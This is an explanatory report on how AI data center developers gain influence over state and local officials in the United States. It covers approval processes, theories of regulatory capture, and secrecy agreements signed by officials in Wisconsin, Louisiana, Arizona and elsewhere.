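# How AI data center developers gain influence over state and local officials, and what it means for overseeing AI

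## Who approves an AI data center, and what counts as capture

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the servers on which companies train and run AI models, along with power and cooling equipment. Data centers of some kind have existed since the early 1990s, but their number and size have grown quickly. Spending on data center construction in the United States rose from $1.8 billion in 2014 to $28.3 billion in 2024, according to *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a report by Rogers, Ota and colleagues on the building boom in Georgia. The developer is the company that seeks approval to build. The end user, whose computing will run in the finished building, is often a different company.

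A data center developer needs permission to use land, water and a great deal of electricity, and it usually wants tax relief as well. In the United States, states, counties, parishes, cities and townships hold most of the power to grant these things. How developers win their consent, whether by persuasion, ordinary bargaining or something worse, matters beyond land use because some of the states that try to attract data centers also write laws about AI. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

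The industry measures a data center mainly by the electricity it can draw, in megawatts. Several campuses now under construction or in planning will draw 1,000 megawatts or more. A campus that draws 1,000 megawatts around the clock uses about as much electricity as 800,000 average American homes. Few places have that much to spare, so the utility has to build substations and transmission lines, and perhaps a power plant. Many cooling systems use water to carry away the servers' heat, and backup generators burn diesel. The buildings cover land that was often farmland or forest. Different public bodies oversee the power supply, water use, generators and land use, and the developer needs all of them to agree.

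### The approvals, in order

The process usually begins when the developer, or a consultant working for it, asks an economic development agency for sites with a given number of acres and megawatts. These agencies are public or partly private bodies that recruit companies to a place and negotiate the terms. The agency makes no legal decision at this point, but it chooses which sites to propose.

Next the developer secures a site, which requires only the landowner's agreement. It buys the land or, more often at this stage, an option, which is the right to buy the land at an agreed price within a set period.

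Several government bodies decide on subsidies for data centers. The state legislature writes the exemptions, and 36 states have laws authorizing tax incentives for data centers, according to one industry count that Rogers and colleagues cite. A state revenue or commerce department then decides whether a project qualifies. A county board, a city council or, in some states, a school board votes on any property tax abatement, which is an agreement to reduce or cancel those taxes for a number of years.

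The next decision is whether the land can be used for a data center. A planning commission typically holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected council or county board votes on the rezoning or special permit. If the site lies outside the city limits and the developer wants city services, it may ask the city council to annex the land. Some places have no such vote. Texas counties, for instance, have almost no zoning power.

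Water generally comes from the city or county utility. Rogers and colleagues explain that data centers tend to buy from these municipal systems instead of drawing on rivers or wells of their own, so the local utility feels the strain first; they cite an estimate that a Georgia facility may need as much as a quarter of a community's supply. Above the utility stands a state environmental agency, which in Georgia is the Environmental Protection Division, and which controls withdrawals from rivers and aquifers. The same kind of agency usually issues the air permit, under the federal Clean Air Act, for the generators and for any gas plant on the site. (Some developers now build their own gas plants to run on while they wait for a grid connection.)

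The largest item is the power contract, which the developer negotiates with the local utility. If investors own the utility, as with Georgia Power, a state utility commission approves its rates, its new power plants and, in many states, its largest contracts. If a city or a cooperative owns the utility, the utility's own board usually decides, with little or no state review.

This order is typical but not fixed. Developers pursue several approvals at once, and many settle the electricity first, since a site without power is useless to them. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026), a study based on an inventory of 2,191 projects, points out that developers can buy land, sign contracts and discuss incentives before residents hear that a project exists. By the time of the zoning hearing, the developer has already put money into the site, and the officials who backed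 the project have a decision to defend.

No single public body reviews the whole deal. The council votes on land, the commission on electricity and the state agency on air, and each may reasonably treat the others' questions as outside its remit. Only the developer takes part in every negotiation. But a developer that needs seven separate approvals can fail at any one of them, and a company with a captive county board may still face an uncooperative water utility.

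### What capture means

Capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers public decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas economists had tended to assume that governments regulate to protect the public.

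Stigler argues that a voter who loses a few dollars a year from a policy has no reason to spend time learning about it, while an industry that gains millions does. A politician who refuses the industry makes a determined enemy and earns almost no gratitude, because the many voters who would each have lost a little never notice. Parties also need votes and resources, which an industry can supply. In return, Stigler writes, industries want direct subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, price-fixing, and help for products that go with their own, as when airlines backed federal subsidies for airports. Data center companies seeking publicly financed power lines would fit the same description.

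Stigler's best evidence came from truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the 48 states, weight limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railroad hauls were longer (so trucks competed less) and where highways were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and under a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

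Stigler thought small industries were generally shut out of politics unless they had some special advantage, such as being concentrated in a sparsely settled political subdivision. A single data center developer in a county of ten thousand people has a similar advantage. But a finished data center employs few people and so brings few votes, which means the developer's influence has to come from money, land deals and the promise of tax revenue.

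Stigler's method is flawed because it infers who caused a policy from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this a casual standard and repeat the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation moves income from someone to someone else, so a search for winners always succeeds. They also discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president not to fight the new federal railroad commission, because it could "be made, of great use to the railroads". The letter proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though scholars have long quoted it as proof that capture happened.

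In place of this they propose a test with three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should

1. state what the public interest is, in terms definite enough that someone could show them to be mistaken;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted on the intention, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

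For a data center, the statement of the public interest might be that the project should pay more in tax than it costs in services and should not raise anyone else's electricity bill. The shift might be a departure from the county's written policy on abatements, or from the terms other large employers received. Showing the industry's part requires records of who drafted what and who asked whom. This requirement is hard to meet, and Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss real cases, though they think false alarms are more common. They consider the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the American market for decades, the nearest thing to a proven American case, but even there they find insufficient proof that the airlines brought the result about.

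Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public still comes out ahead. They wrote about regulation, and most data center approvals are closer to deals, but the distinction applies well enough. A county that gave up more tax revenue than it had to, and still gained from the project, would be a case of weak capture if the developer's efforts were the cause. A county that would have been better off without the project would be a case of strong capture. Weak capture calls for better bargaining, and strong capture for refusing the deal. Both kinds must be repeated, so a single bad contract may not be capture.

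Older writers focused on industries that seek regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, where companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. This is the more natural worry with a developer that wants permits quickly and on light conditions. Capture does not require bribes or favors. An official may depend on the industry for expertise and information, or may come to share its assumptions after years of working with it, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. A county that has only the developer's figures for water use, jobs and revenue will tend to reach the developer's conclusions in good faith. Carpenter and Moss count these cases as capture only if they meet the same test as any other, which is that the company set out to shape what officials believe and the public lost by it.

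### Other explanations for the same deal

Officials can give a developer a generous deal without having been captured by it, because they may have wanted the deal all along. In *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976), the sociologist Harvey Molotch argued that the people most involved in local politics are those who profit when land becomes more valuable: property owners, real estate agents, lawyers, bankers, and the local newspaper, whose sales rise with the population. They agree on growth even when they disagree on other issues. Officials help attract industry, and the public pays for the extra pipes and wires. On this account, a county board may favor a data center without anyone steering it towards one.

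Molotch described growth in many places as a transfer of wealth from residents to a local elite, and he doubted its chief selling point, jobs. He argued that local growth moves jobs from one place to another without adding to the national total, and that newcomers arrive to compete for them. About half of the 25 American metropolitan areas that grew fastest in the 1950s had unemployment above the national figure, as did about half of the 25 that grew fastest in the 1960s. So the public may well lose even where the developer has done nothing improper, because the pressure came from local landowners. Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than the regulated industry can capture a decision. Molotch's theory fits data centers imperfectly, since he measured growth by population, and a data center brings land sales and taxable property but hardly any new residents.

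The political scientist Paul Peterson pointed out in *City Limits and the Study of Urban Politics* (1981) that cities cannot issue currency, put tariffs on imports or forbid outsiders to enter. Investment can leave, and a city that loses it has less to tax. Peterson concluded that cities choose policies in the interest of the city as a whole, under constraints from outside, and that contests for power inside the city explain those policies much less than most scholars supposed. On this view, a tax break looks like the market price of investment, and a mayor who grants one may be getting the best deal available. The argument assumes that the project is worth having and that the company could build elsewhere. Miklian observes that the threat to build elsewhere frightens officials who want the investment but means little to residents who would be glad to see it go. The company's choice of sites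 is also narrowed by its need for power, suitable land and fast network connections.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper found in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that the more voters care about an issue, the less influence business has over the rules that govern it. He studied hostile corporate takeovers, which few voters follow, and argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that managers won more through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference than through campaign donations. His account is partly an alternative explanation to capture and partly a description of the conditions in which capture thrives. Quiet influence doesn't prove wrongdoing, and Culpepper noted in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that powerful Danish labor unions get their way by the same discreet means. His finding can be tested on data centers. If developers' influence depends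 on public inattention, their terms should get worse once a project becomes known, and they should be willing to give something up to delay disclosure.

A county can agree to poor terms because it lacks staff, without anyone steering it toward them. A rural county may have a part-time board, one planner and a lawyer it shares with other clients. It may negotiate one data center in its history, while the developer has negotiated dozens. Carpenter and Moss list mistakes among the things that can pass for capture. The line between a mistake and capture blurs when the developer knows that the county cannot check its figures and takes advantage of that.

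### Whether local governments are easier to capture

James Madison, one of the authors of the American constitution, held that small political units fall more easily to a faction than large ones. The economists Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), examined the claim with a model of elections. Two parties compete for voters who are poor, middle-income or rich. Informed voters judge the parties largely by their policies. Uninformed voters respond to campaign spending, and a lobby of the rich supplies the money on condition that the parties adopt policies it likes. Each party ends up maximizing a weighted sum of the three classes' welfare. The weight of the poor or the middle class is its share of the population times the fraction of its members who are informed. The rich get something extra:

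weight of the rich = their share of the population × (fraction of them who are informed + *L* × *E* × *W*)

Here *L* is the fraction of the rich who pay into the lobby, *E* is the effectiveness of campaign money, and *W* is the party's chance of winning. *E* rises with the number of uninformed voters. If every voter is informed, *E* is zero, so the extra term disappears and policy serves average welfare.

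In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, local and national governments are equally prone to capture if their electorates are alike. Local government is easier to capture, as Madison thought, where voters follow national politics more closely than local politics, or where the rich organize more easily in one town than across a country. The same holds where one party dominates a district, since the lobby can back a near-certain winner. But local swings in loyalty can also make a local result harder to predict, which gives the lobby less reason to invest in the favorite. And a national campaign can move its money to the districts where it sways the most voters, which makes influence cheaper to buy at the national level. Local control tends to mean more capture in very unequal districts and less in equal ones. Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that theory cannot settle which level is easier to capture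 and that the question needs empirical study.

A developer differs from the lobby in the model in ways that mostly make the problem worse at the local level. It is one company, so it has no members who might avoid paying their share. It deals with officials already in office, so it hardly needs to win an election. Voters' ignorance helps it more directly, because officials can agree to terms that nobody will hold them accountable for. It also chooses its county, whereas the rich in the model do not choose where they live. Even if most counties would bargain hard, a developer that approaches twenty can settle in one that won't.

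Four questions apply to any mechanism by which developers gain influence, whether it is a secrecy agreement, a tax break or a power contract. The first is who asked for it. If the agency offered it before hearing from the company, the officials' own wish for growth, or competition with the next county, is a more likely explanation than the company's influence. The second is whether the official gave up money, information or the freedom to decide differently later. The third is what the public lost compared with a realistic alternative, not an ideal one. The fourth is whether anyone can undo it. A thirty-year contract is harder to undo than an ordinance, which a council can repeal at its next meeting, and will still be in force after most of the officials who voted for it have left office.

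## Economic development agencies as the first point of contact

A developer has ordinary commercial reasons for going to an economic development agency before any elected council. It first wants to know which sites have enough land and electricity. A council can't tell it that, but an agency keeps lists of sites, knows the utilities and can negotiate state subsidies. A council also does most of its business in public, so if a company presented its plan there before securing land, nearby owners would raise their prices and rivals would learn where it meant to build. Agency staff can talk to a company for a year without anyone holding a vote.

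A developer's inquiry often comes through a site consultant, a firm that companies hire to compare locations. The consultant sends agencies in several states a request for information that describes what the client needs and identifies the client only by a code name. State staff forward the request to local agencies and electric utilities, many of which have their own recruiters, and compile a list of sites from the replies. The company narrows the list, and at some point the company or the agency asks the people in the talks to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

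### One inquiry in Beaver Dam

Meta is building a $1 billion data center in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people. Governor Tony Evers and other officials had picked out the site for a major development as early as 2019. In August 2023, a shell company called Balloonist LLC signed a nondisclosure agreement with the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), the state's recruiting agency. That December it signed another with the Beaver Dam Area Development Corporation, a nonprofit that recruits businesses for the city. According to Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (January 2026), the second agreement referred to a "project" without mentioning Meta or a data center, and it barred the corporation from revealing even that the project existed.

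The elected council became involved later, voting 12–0 in July 2024 for a predevelopment agreement with Degas LLC, another shell company. In November it created a tax incremental finance district, which lets a city spend the future growth in an area's property taxes on developing that area. The agendas and minutes of the two meetings do not mention a data center. In February 2025, WEDC signed a contract exempting Degas from sales tax on its purchases for the project, according to Wisconsin's public radio network, WPR. The same month the development corporation told the public about a "potential data center project" but did not name the company. News reports linked Meta to the project in April, and Meta confirmed its involvement in December.

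Trent Campbell, who leads the development corporation, told Wisconsin Watch that for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the data center would go ahead, and that the city had been as open as it could. This is a reasonable defense of the early months, because many inquiries come to nothing and publicizing each one would worry residents needlessly. It is weaker from July 2024 on, because a resident who read the agenda could not tell what the twelve council members were voting on, whatever the members themselves knew.

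Companies may also brief officials one at a time. In DeForest, a village near Madison, staff were discussing strategy with the developer QTS and the utility Alliant Energy in March 2025, seven months before residents heard of a $12 billion proposal. The village planner wrote that seeking approvals without disclosing "any details of the project or operations will be difficult". In September, trustees were offered individual meetings with the developer. A private conversation with one trustee does not count as a public meeting, as a gathering of most of the board ordinarily would. In November, the village president told residents that the trustees had learned of the project only in the last couple of weeks.

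### How an agency's legal form affects open records

An economic development agency can be a state department, a public corporation, a nonprofit arm of a city or a special district with its own board. The public's right to see its files depends on which of these it is.

Louisiana Economic Development (LED) is a state department run by a secretary the governor appoints. The Louisiana Legislature's *Economic development negotiations* lets it keep the records of a negotiation confidential if the company asks in writing, gives its reasons and asserts that the talks depend on confidentiality. The secretary must also decide, giving reasons, that disclosure would harm the talks, and must publish a general notice of the negotiation within ten days. The protection begins when LED answers a request for information, so it covers nearly all of the early stage. It lasts twelve months, and the secretary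 can renew it once, but it ends sooner if either side abandons the talks or a proposal goes before a public body in an open meeting.

The governor and the leaders of both parties in the legislature choose the sixteen voting directors of the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), a public corporation. The legislature opened all of WEDC's records to the public except confidential tax information and records on pending grants, loans and projects that, "in the opinion of the corporation, must remain confidential" to protect their "competitive nature".

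Nearly every word of this short clause gives the agency more room than Louisiana's law does. The clause does not define "pending" or set a time limit, and in Menomonie a project was still pending three years after WEDC signed an NDA about it. It relies on WEDC's own opinion. The company does not have to request secrecy, and the clause does not require WEDC to publish a notice that a confidential negotiation is under way. "Competitive" is vague, since it could refer to states competing for a company or to companies competing for a market, and the public has a stake only in the first. The wording is older than the agency. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Records of the authority* (2010) applied almost the same words to a state body that handled housing projects and development loans, where the competition was presumably between applicants for money.

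The clause permits WEDC to withhold a file, but unlike an NDA, it does not require WEDC to do so or prohibit its staff from talking. WEDC gave reporters the Menomonie agreement in 2026 while the proposal was still pending.

Nonprofits, the third form, once offered a way to avoid open-records law entirely. The leading Wisconsin case came from Beaver Dam. Benson (2008), in *Development groups weigh impact of verdict*, described how the same Beaver Dam corporation negotiated secretly with Wal-Mart for months in 2003 over a $55 million distribution center. In *State v. Beaver Dam Area Development Corporation* (2008), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered all the corporation's circumstances and held that it was "quasi-governmental" and had to obey the open-meetings and public-records laws. Public money was its only funding, its office was in the municipal building, and its only client was the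 city, which would receive its assets if it closed. A nonprofit with looser ties may fall outside the laws, as a group that leased a county park did, according to Goodman (2019) in *What Constitutes a Quasi-governmental Corporation Subject to Wisconsin Public Records Law?*

So the corporation that signed with Balloonist had been subject to open-records law for fifteen years. This did little to help residents, because they couldn't request records they didn't know existed, and in 2023 nobody outside the talks had heard of Balloonist. Louisiana's public notice requirement partly addresses this problem, although the notice need not name the company or the place.

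Special districts and joint authorities add another step between negotiators and voters. In Georgia, Jasper, Morgan, Newton and Walton counties share a development authority, and no single elected commission is accountable for it. In Louisiana, a state-created body called the England Economic and Industrial Development District negotiated a $3.6 billion data center at Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people. Every member of its board signed an NDA, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (August 2026). The board approved the deal in April 2026 at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. If the parish had kept its negotiating records confidential under the Louisiana Legislature's *Local government economic development negotiations* of 2024, its chief executive would have needed the elected parish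 council's vote before entering into any agreement. That law covers only parishes and municipalities, so it did not apply to the district.

### What agencies are rewarded for

The Wisconsin Legislature instructs WEDC's board to support companies that invest and create jobs, and to set measurable goals, each with at least one numerical benchmark. Every year WEDC must report the jobs its programs created or retained in each municipality, the tax benefits it allocated, and how the results compared with what it expected. These reporting requirements do not cover how much power or water a project uses or what the city spends on services for it. In Louisiana, Governor Jeff Landry measures success by investment, which he puts at more than $60 billion since he took office in January 2024.

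Data centers look much better when agencies measure investment than when they measure jobs. The Boyce campus should bring 200 permanent jobs, or one for every $18 million invested. An agency that counts dollars will want such a project more than one that counts jobs, without any company having to persuade it. These agencies provide a salaried staff for the growth coalition that Molotch described.

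The other recruiters have their own reasons to favor a large project. An investor-owned utility earns a regulated return on the plants and lines it builds, so it stands to profit from a customer that needs a new power plant. Site consultants work for the company, and some charge a share of the subsidies they obtain. There are checks, such as WEDC's power to cancel a data center's sales tax exemption and charge a penalty if the developer misses its investment target. But the same agency recruits the company, certifies it for the exemption and polices it afterwards.

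### Five state agreements in Wisconsin

WEDC's part in the secrecy became public only in October 2026. In *State Data Center NDAs Far More Extensive Than Public Knew*, written for Wisconsin Watch, Kertscher (2026) obtained agreements covering five places. He had asked for every NDA the agency had signed on very large data centers but did not get them all, so there may be others. Kertscher puts the gap for Beaver Dam at 19 months, but the announcement came in February 2025, so the gap was 18 months.

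| Place | Company or project | State NDA | Local NDA | Public announcement | Gap between state NDA and announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menomonie | Balloonist LLC | August 2023 | February 2024 | July 2025 | 23 months |
| Beaver Dam | Balloonist LLC (for Meta) | August 2023 | December 2023 | February 2025 | 18 months |
| DeForest | QTS | February 2025 | None | October 2025 | 8 months |
| Mount Pleasant | Microsoft | January 2023 | None | March 2023 | 2 months |
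| Port Washington | OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage | July 2025 | None | January 2025 | NDAs signed 6 months after |

The Port Washington agreements came after the city had announced the project, so they can only have protected details that the companies shared later. The city of Janesville likewise signed an NDA two months after announcing that developers had approached it. These cases support WEDC's statement that NDAs are a tool for exchanging business information while a company weighs an investment. It is also hard to object to two months of silence in Mount Pleasant.

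Two months after signing its own NDA, Menomonie's city council voted unanimously to define "warehousing" in its land use rules so as to include data centers. Residents did not learn that anyone wanted to build one for another fifteen months. The mayor then put the project on hold, and in January 2026 the council reversed the definition. Because of the secrecy, the public lost the chance to object to the rule change, but the council was able to undo it. A long silence also did not guarantee the developer's success. A University of Wisconsin report, CROWE (2026), lists the Menomonie negotiations as paused in July 2026 and records that DeForest rejected the annexation QTS needed.

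At least one good example supports agencies' concern that refusing secrecy loses projects. In Kertscher's *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped* (2026), the chair of a town in Columbia County told a company that the process would have to be public, and the company did not pursue the deal. But a $10 billion data center is under construction in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, where the parish president, Kenny Havard, declined to use NDAs and the parish posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the signed contract on its website. Two cases are limited evidence, but they show that some companies require secrecy and others only prefer it. An agency that offers an NDA at the outset never finds out whether the company requires one.

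### Louisiana's two tracks

Louisiana's agency went further than Wisconsin's and asked elected officials to sign NDAs. Based on records requests, the Gulf States Newsroom, a collaboration of public radio stations, and Type Investigations, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in March 2026 that at least 50 public officials had signed NDAs with LED since Landry took office. The signers included state legislators, mayors, city council members, sheriffs and school superintendents, and every parish in the state was represented by at least one signer. No elected official had signed one in the last four years under Landry's predecessor, John Bel Edwards.

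The reporting began with Abigail Whittington, a Shreveport resident who heard in November 2025 that a data center might be coming. She asked her mayor and the area's legislators, and none gave her an answer. In February 2026 Landry announced that Amazon would build a $12 billion data center there.

Officials involved in a project may be asked to sign two nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Louisiana Economic Development (LED) has a standard NDA, which it uses to bring elected officials and other state agencies into early talks under code names such as "Project Gondor". On larger projects, the company often adds an NDA written by its own lawyers. Meta required one from everyone who took part in negotiations over Hyperion, its $50 billion campus in Richland Parish. WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026) showed that the governor had signed one with a Meta subsidiary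 in April 2024. LED's secretary, Susan Bourgeois, explained that the agency's NDA covers the discussions in general and the company's covers the more sensitive details. An official who has signed both may need permission from both the agency and the company before speaking.

By August 2026 the count had risen to 54, but news outlets disagreed on what the number refers to. Michigan Public, carrying a Gulf States Newsroom story, reported at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials, on projects of various types. KPEL's *As SpaceX Nears a Vermilion Parish Deal* described it as 54 elected officials. The first version is safer because it comes from the newsroom that did the counting, and because one person can sign both a general agreement and a project agreement. The earlier figure of 50 counted people, including school superintendents, who are not elected. Both figures are minimums based on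 the records the state had released at the time, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that four more officials signed in between.

Legislators make up most of the total. KATC's *Some Louisiana lawmakers backing out of NDAs* (July 2026) reported that 77 percent of state senators had signed, or 30 of 39, along with at least 14 of the 105 House members. Type Investigations' *Gag order* (2026) reported that more than 100 state employees also signed NDAs with the governor's office, but those are separate agreements and are not included in either count.

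### Whether NDAs let more officials in

Bourgeois disputes critics' view of the agreements. "We use NDAs to be more forthcoming," she told the reporters. She argues that companies will not talk if they expect leaks. A publicly traded company may be unable to tell even its shareholders about a plan before the formal announcement, and a company comparing Louisiana with Mississippi does not want either state to know the other's offer. On this view, the governor's office and LED would negotiate alone without NDAs, while signing them lets legislators hear about a project early and advise on their own districts. State Senator Jeremy Stine agrees that signing lets legislators take part in the discussions, though when a local station asked which project his NDA had led to, he could not name one.

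The argument is probably right that more legislators know about pending deals than knew under Edwards, and a senator who has heard the details can object in private before the terms are final. That is a real gain for officials who would otherwise know nothing, but not every official was in that position. Shreveport's mayor, Tom Arceneaux, said he had previously taken part in business discussions without signing anything.

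Some legislators, and Lieutenant Governor Billy Nungesser, signed "general NDAs" that cover any LED project. Many of those legislators sit on committees that handle bills that could benefit such projects, and Bourgeois confirmed that they could not discuss LED projects if someone asked about them at the legislature. In 2026 lawmakers considered tax bills for aerospace manufacturers, including a sales tax rebate for companies that spend at least $1 billion and create 200 jobs. Muller, reporting for the *Louisiana Illuminator*, found that a few officials, including legislators, knew more about a project the state was competing for but could not speak about it publicly because they had signed NDAs. A committee member bound by an NDA might know which company would collect the rebate, or that the company would come without it, and be unable to tell colleagues before they voted. Nobody has shown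 that an NDA changed a vote, but the agreements prevent legislators from sharing what they know in a hearing, which is the ordinary way for one legislator's knowledge to improve a law.

The NDAs also bind people who have learned nothing in return. Senator Bob Hensgens declined to sign one about an aerospace project in his area. WBRZ's *Why some Louisiana lawmakers are now backing out of NDA deals* (2026) reports that state officials then told him he was already under a "blanket" agreement that LED had offered to every senator the year before. He has asked LED to end it. Representative Danny McCormick, whose district will house part of the Amazon project, said nobody asked him to sign, probably "because they know my feelings on it", and that he heard about the project when the public did. If McCormick is right about the reason, LED gave the early access that Bourgeois describes to officials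 it expected to be agreeable.

Ralph Hennessy, who runs the district that negotiated the Boyce data center, said the developer, Applied Digital, required the NDAs. The company's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said he would love to get away from them because they feel "sneaky to people". He said Applied Digital uses them mainly to keep officials from breaking insider trading rules, and that it generally leaves local officials to decide how to involve the public. These NDAs do look like a developer's demand, but LED's own look more like the administration's choice. Large companies were already asking governments for NDAs in 2018, when Amazon ran its contest for a second headquarters, yet no elected official signed one with LED in the four years before Landry arrived in 2024. The data center boom began at about the same time as his term, which makes the comparison less clear, but Bourgeois herself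 called the practice a "very intentional decision" of his administration. On the test that Carpenter and Moss propose, that counts against capture as the explanation for LED's agreements, even if developers have welcomed the result. In November 2026, after several legislators had asked to be released from their NDAs, Bourgeois said the agency would "stay the course" (Hawkins 2026, *State officials defend NDAs, say they will continue to use them*).

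## Nondisclosure agreements signed by public officials

Louisiana's recruiting agency uses its own nondisclosure agreement. Elsewhere, the company usually supplies the agreement and asks officials to sign it. Cuccaro and Mulligan (2026) write in *Can Local Governments Approve Nondisclosure Agreements?*, a bulletin for local government lawyers in North Carolina, that local officials do not propose NDAs themselves and sign only because the company insists. Some companies want the city or county itself to sign, so that the promise covers everyone who works for it. Others want individual officials to sign, which warns each of them that the company will hold them personally liable for damages.

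### The Pima County agreement

In March 2023, Pima County, Arizona, which includes Tucson, signed an NDA with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS was the prospective user of Project Blue, a complex of up to ten data centers on 290 acres that the county owned. Arizona Luminaria (2025), a local news site, obtained the agreement through a records request, and the Arizona Daily Star quoted its terms at greater length. The county's procurement director signed it under authority that the elected board of supervisors had delegated to that office. Matt Heinz, one of the supervisors, told Arizona Luminaria that he had been bound by an NDA he hadn't known about.

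The table compares this agreement with one that the city manager of Coweta, Oklahoma, signed with the developer IPI Management, and with the clauses that Cuccaro and Mulligan advise local lawyers to add. The Coweta terms come from The Frontier, an Oklahoma newsroom. IPI, later known as Beale Infrastructure, is also the developer of Project Blue.

| Subject | Pima County and AWS, March 2023 | Coweta and IPI, May 2024 | North Carolina model clauses |
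|---|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Nonpublic information that the company marks confidential or that "reasonably should be considered" so | Everything either side provides, marked or not | Trade secrets, if the company marks each page |
| Existence of the talks | Confidential | Confidential, as is the agreement itself | No clause hides it |
| Who can know | Not even county staff can learn the end user's name, unless the law requires it | Legal counsel, and anyone else who signs an NDA | Lawyers, auditors, consultants and other experts who need to know |
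| Records requests | County obeys records law but gives Amazon 10 days' notice | Not reported | Government notifies the company and releases the record unless it objects within 10 days |
| Duration | Five years or until the project is complete, whichever comes first | No end date | One year, and one more for the duty of confidentiality |
| Remedies | Not reported | Court order and damages | No liability for releases under records law; company pays the cost of defending secrecy |

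When an agreement covers information that "reasonably should be considered" confidential, the official has to guess what the company would want kept secret, and the safest choice is to say nothing. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reports that Amazon used the same wording in agreements with Fredericksburg and Stafford County in Virginia. Under the North Carolina clause, the company has to decide page by page what is secret.

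The limit on who could know the name affected a vote. The supervisors approved the land sale 3–2 in June 2025, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026), so one changed vote would have stopped it. A few weeks later the board's chair, Rex Scott, who supported the project, told the Arizona Daily Star that the board had never received any communication naming the end user. Cuccaro and Mulligan suggest that the governing board approve in open session any NDA that binds the whole government, a safeguard Pima County did not have.

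The ten days' notice gives Amazon time to ask a court to block a release. The North Carolina clauses require similar notice, but the government must release the record if the company doesn't object. Giving notice also has a risk. Cuccaro and Mulligan describe a case in which a North Carolina court treated an agency's request for a company's views as evidence that the agency accepted that the documents might contain trade secrets.

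Neither news outlet reported what remedies Amazon has under the Pima agreement. *Nondisclosure Agreement* (2019), a blank form from Fort Bend County, Texas, shows what such contracts can contain. Its definition of confidential information nearly matches Amazon's Virginia wording, but the form does not name the company, which may reveal its identity after the agency has signed. The agency must return or destroy all documents on request, including its own summaries of them. The agency also agrees in advance that a breach could cause "irreparable harm", which a company normally has to show to win an injunction. The contract renews automatically after three years unless someone cancels it, and the duty of secrecy lasts at least five years after the contract ends. The form allows disclosure under an order from a government body with authority over the agency, but it has no clause on requests from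 the public.

A lawyer could remove or soften most of these terms, but officials have to consult one first. When the developer Oppidan emailed North Mankato, Minnesota, to ask whether the city could sign an NDA, the city said yes five minutes later, according to Government Technology's *Minnesota Data Center Approvals Happening With Secrecy*, which republished a *Minnesota Star Tribune* investigation.

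### NDAs against open-records and open-meetings laws

A contract cannot override a statute. North Carolina's legislature made this explicit in 2023 by barring local governments from using an NDA to restrict access to records that the public is entitled to see. It also made the NDA a public record, unless state law makes its existence confidential. Cuccaro and Mulligan doubt that this exception will often apply, because a code name already protects the company's identity. In a Virginia dispute over license plate cameras, a Roanoke judge held that open-records law prevails over localities' contracts with private companies (Cardinal News, 2025).

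But records laws have exemptions. Virginia's exemptions, like the clause that covers Wisconsin's recruiting agency, permit officials to withhold a document but do not require it. The Virginia Coalition for Open Government, which campaigns for public access, points out that an agency can make an exception to its own policy more easily than it can break a contract. An NDA can therefore require officials to withhold documents that the law would let them release. The Franklin News-Post reported that Orange County, Virginia, on its lawyer's advice, at first withheld the NDAs themselves under an exemption for proprietary records that companies supply under a promise of confidentiality. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, sued. Its *Breaking update on PEC’s VFOIA lawsuit against Orange County* (2023) reports that in November 2023 the county handed over agreements that ten officials,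 some of them elected supervisors, had signed for Amazon's benefit.

Records laws also cover documents but not conversations. Cuccaro and Mulligan explain that an official can repeat everything said in a closed meeting, and that companies want NDAs partly to prevent this. In an article for NAIOP, a trade association for commercial property developers, developers' lawyers Eli Redfern and Sean Byrne suggest showing officials documents in person or on a video call without giving them copies. They add that an NDA can look more like an ordinary commercial one if a chamber of commerce or similar body negotiates for the government. If an official has only looked at a document, residents have no copy to request, and an NDA bars the official from describing it to them.

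Open-meetings laws have a similar gap because they ordinarily do not cover individual briefings like those offered to trustees in DeForest. The Frontier found emails showing that developers briefed members of public boards in Claremore and Coweta one or two at a time to stay below a quorum, the number of members that would make a briefing a public meeting. Claremore's economic development director offered to approach one county commissioner alone "to avoid quorum prompting a meeting notice". The city manager, John Feary, who had followed a three-hour protest over another data center in Tulsa County, urged a Beale executive to talk privately with members of the tax incentive district before its first public meeting. He wanted that meeting to deal only with appointing members. The city says it followed the law. Beale benefited from these arrangements, but city staff suggested them, so the emails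 are better evidence of officials' own preference than of pressure from the company.
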